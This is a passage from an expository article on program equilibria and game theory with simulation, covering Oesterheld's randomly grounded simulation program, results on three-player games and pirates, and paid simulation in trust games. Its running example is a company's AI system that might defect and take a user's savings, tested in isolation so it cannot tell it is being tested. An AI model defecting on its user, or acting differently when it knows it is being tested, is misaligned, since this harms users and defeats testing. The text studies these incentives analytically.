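Let ε be 0.05, and suppose both players submit this program. The first program has a 5% chance of cooperating outright. If it doesn't, it runs the second, which also has a 5% chance of stopping the chain, and so on. The chain has an average of 1/0.05 = 20 levels, consisting of the program that is actually playing and 19 simulations. The chance that it goes beyond 100 levels is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that it never ends is zero.

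The program at the last level cooperates without simulating anyone. The program one level up copies that cooperation, and so does each program above it, back to the top. The two programs therefore cooperate every time, although each cooperates without simulating the other only 5% of the time.

Against DefectBot, the program loses only when it cooperates outright, which happens in 5% of games. It then gets 0 instead of 1, so it averages 0.95. DefectBot averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.20, far less than the 3 its owner could have had by submitting a cooperative program.

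Defecting only occasionally doesn't pay either. If an opponent defects with probability *q* and can't tell whether it is being simulated, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 1 − 0.95*q*. The opponent then averages

3 − 0.85*q* − 0.95*q*²,

which is highest when *q* is zero. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to one third. A smaller ε reduces the loss to defectors but lengthens the chain. At ε = 0.01, the loss occurs in only 1% of games, but the chain averages 100 levels.

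The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld's program makes only a single decision, but the level of simulation that cooperates outright corresponds to the first round, and each level above it to a later round. Oesterheld generalised this to other two-player games and showed that a program made from a repeated-game strategy inherits some of that strategy's properties, such as how far an opponent can exploit it.

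Filan thinks it wasteful for two such programs to call each other about 20 times when the outcome is already clear, whereas a FairBot's proof takes no longer when the programmer wants more safety against defectors. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and either pick the number of levels at random and compute the result directly, or determine that the result is always "cooperate".

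Oesterheld's program also achieves mutual cooperation with some programs that search for proofs. One simple kind cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Because Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, this statement is true and easy to prove. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and Oesterheld's program, on simulating it, cooperates too. Players can thus cooperate without agreeing on a method. But Oesterheld's program also cooperates with CooperateBot. A program that compared two simulations to check whether its own defection would be punished could set off a rapidly growing tree of further simulations.

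### More than two programs

The number of simulations also grows too fast when there are three players. Suppose each program acts immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates both of its opponents. Each program then starts 1.9 more programs on average. A program that doesn't act immediately finishes only if both of its simulations finish, so the probability *h* that the process ever ends satisfies *h* = 0.05 + 0.95*h*². The relevant solution is *h* = 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, so nearly 95% of games would never finish.

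Each program could simulate only one randomly chosen opponent. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who sees a defection can defect in response. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example where it isn't enough because one player has to punish whoever defected first. If that player simulates only one opponent and sees it defect, the player can't tell whether the opponent defected first or was punishing someone else.

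Their solution coordinates when the programs stop. All programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program proceeds as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one that is smaller than ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is zero, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs therefore get smaller values of *T*.
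4. It looks at what everyone did in these simulations, as if they were the earlier rounds of a repeated game, and responds.

Because *T* falls at every level, the simulations are at most *T* levels deep. A program has access to the number of rounds before its own but not the number after, so it can't determine whether it is being simulated. The programs also need to store the results they compute. Otherwise they repeat the same simulations so often that, for small ε, the average running time is infinite even though every game eventually ends.

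With a shared random sequence, programs that simulate each other can sustain any achievable payoffs that are strictly better for each player than what the others could force on them. Without one, they can't sustain all of these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

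Suppose pirate 1's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two pirates use their own random numbers in their simulations, so each sees pirate 1 defect in at most three quarters of cases, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. If both hire a lawyer whenever they see this, they do so together only 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then averages:

- when defecting: 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 14 ≈ 11.19
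- when cooperating: 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 10 ≈ 9.44

Weighted by 3/4 and 1/4, this comes to 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. Punishing pirate 1 by defecting works no better, since pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation and don't punish opponents by refusing to halt can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates. CliqueBots could sustain it, since they check the code itself rather than a sample of what it does. Nobody has determined exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without a shared sequence.

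Taking more samples sometimes helps. In another example from the paper, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all (greedy) or returns $4 (fair). Player 1 therefore prefers to send the money only if player 2 is fair. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulation is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability *q*, player 2 receives an average of (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars. This is $2.25 at *q* = ¼, compared with $2 for always being fair.

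If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, player 2 receives an average of (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) dollars. This is highest at *q* = 0, where it equals $2, so player 2 does best by always being fair. Player 2's program can return "fair" without simulating anyone, so running two simulations doesn't cause a regress.

### Paying to simulate the other player

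If only one side can simulate, the regress disappears, but simulation may cost something. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In its main example, a company called Bobble offers Alice an AI system to manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts the system and it cooperates, she and Bobble split a $50,000 profit equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If she walks away, neither side gains or loses anything.

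Without simulation, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks away. Bobble then shares enough of the code for her to hire a programmer for $7,000 to run the system in isolation and find out what it will do. The system can't tell that it is being tested, or at least can't react to it.

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, both sides randomise:

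- Bobble defects 7% of the time. Blind trust then costs Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 in stolen savings, exactly the price of simulating.
- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Defecting then earns Bobble 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 on average, exactly what it gets by cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so the option to simulate benefits both. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of trust games, where the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player. However, simulation doesn't guarantee the better outcome. There is still an equilibrium in which Bobble defects at least 72% of the time and Alice walks away because Bobble is too rarely honest to be worth simulating.

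Lowering the price of simulation doesn't make Alice use it more. Whether it costs $7,000 or $1,000, she simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble defects less often at the lower price, only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, simulation no longer supports any cooperation, because on average it would cost Alice more than she could gain from it.

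If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it and then choose the best response. The simulated player would then be the leader, like the human in the number-naming game. In the next example, the first player in each pair of payoffs is the simulator:

| | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always prefers left, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. If simulation is free and the simulator uses it, the other player can commit to right. The simulator sees this and plays up. It then gets 1 instead of 2, and the other player gets 2 instead of 1. The simulator would be better off if the other player could see that it was unable to simulate.

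In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. Trading firms' programs already play against each other in the stock market, and Oesterheld gives a similar reason why the firms do not publish their code.

Simulation can also harm both players when cooperation depends on privacy. In an invented example, Bob can stay out of a venture with Alice, or join and protect his share with one of two passwords. If he stays out, both get 0. If he joins and she cooperates, each gets 2. She can instead try to steal by guessing his password. If she guesses right, she gets 3 and he loses 10. If she guesses wrong, she loses 5 and he still gets 2. Without simulation, Bob can pick a password at random. Alice's expected payoff from guessing is then ½ × 3 − ½ × 5 = −1, so she cooperates.

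Now suppose Alice can give up 0.1 of her payoff to learn Bob's choice. If he always joined, she would do this to find out his password and steal, so he mostly stays out. In every equilibrium, his average payoff is 0 and hers is at most 0.2. Alice would gladly promise not to look, but Bob can't check whether she keeps her word.

Kovařík and colleagues also found a game in which the best outcome for both players requires simulation to be neither free nor too expensive to use. Their results assume that the simulator always chooses its best response to what it learns. This excludes threats, such as naming 5 in response to a 9, that a simulator might use to resist a greedy leader. They think it would be worthwhile to drop this assumption in future work.

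They also assume that a simulation reveals the action the other player will actually take, even if that player randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines what happens if the simulator learns only the probabilities. In a simple trust game like Alice's, this kind of simulation creates no new equilibrium that is better for both. Bobble could set the system to defect exactly 20% of the time. Trusting it would then be worth 0.8 × $25,000 − 0.2 × $100,000 = $0 to Alice, no more than walking away. She would gain nothing by paying for a simulation, and without the threat of one, Bobble would have no reason to keep defection that low.
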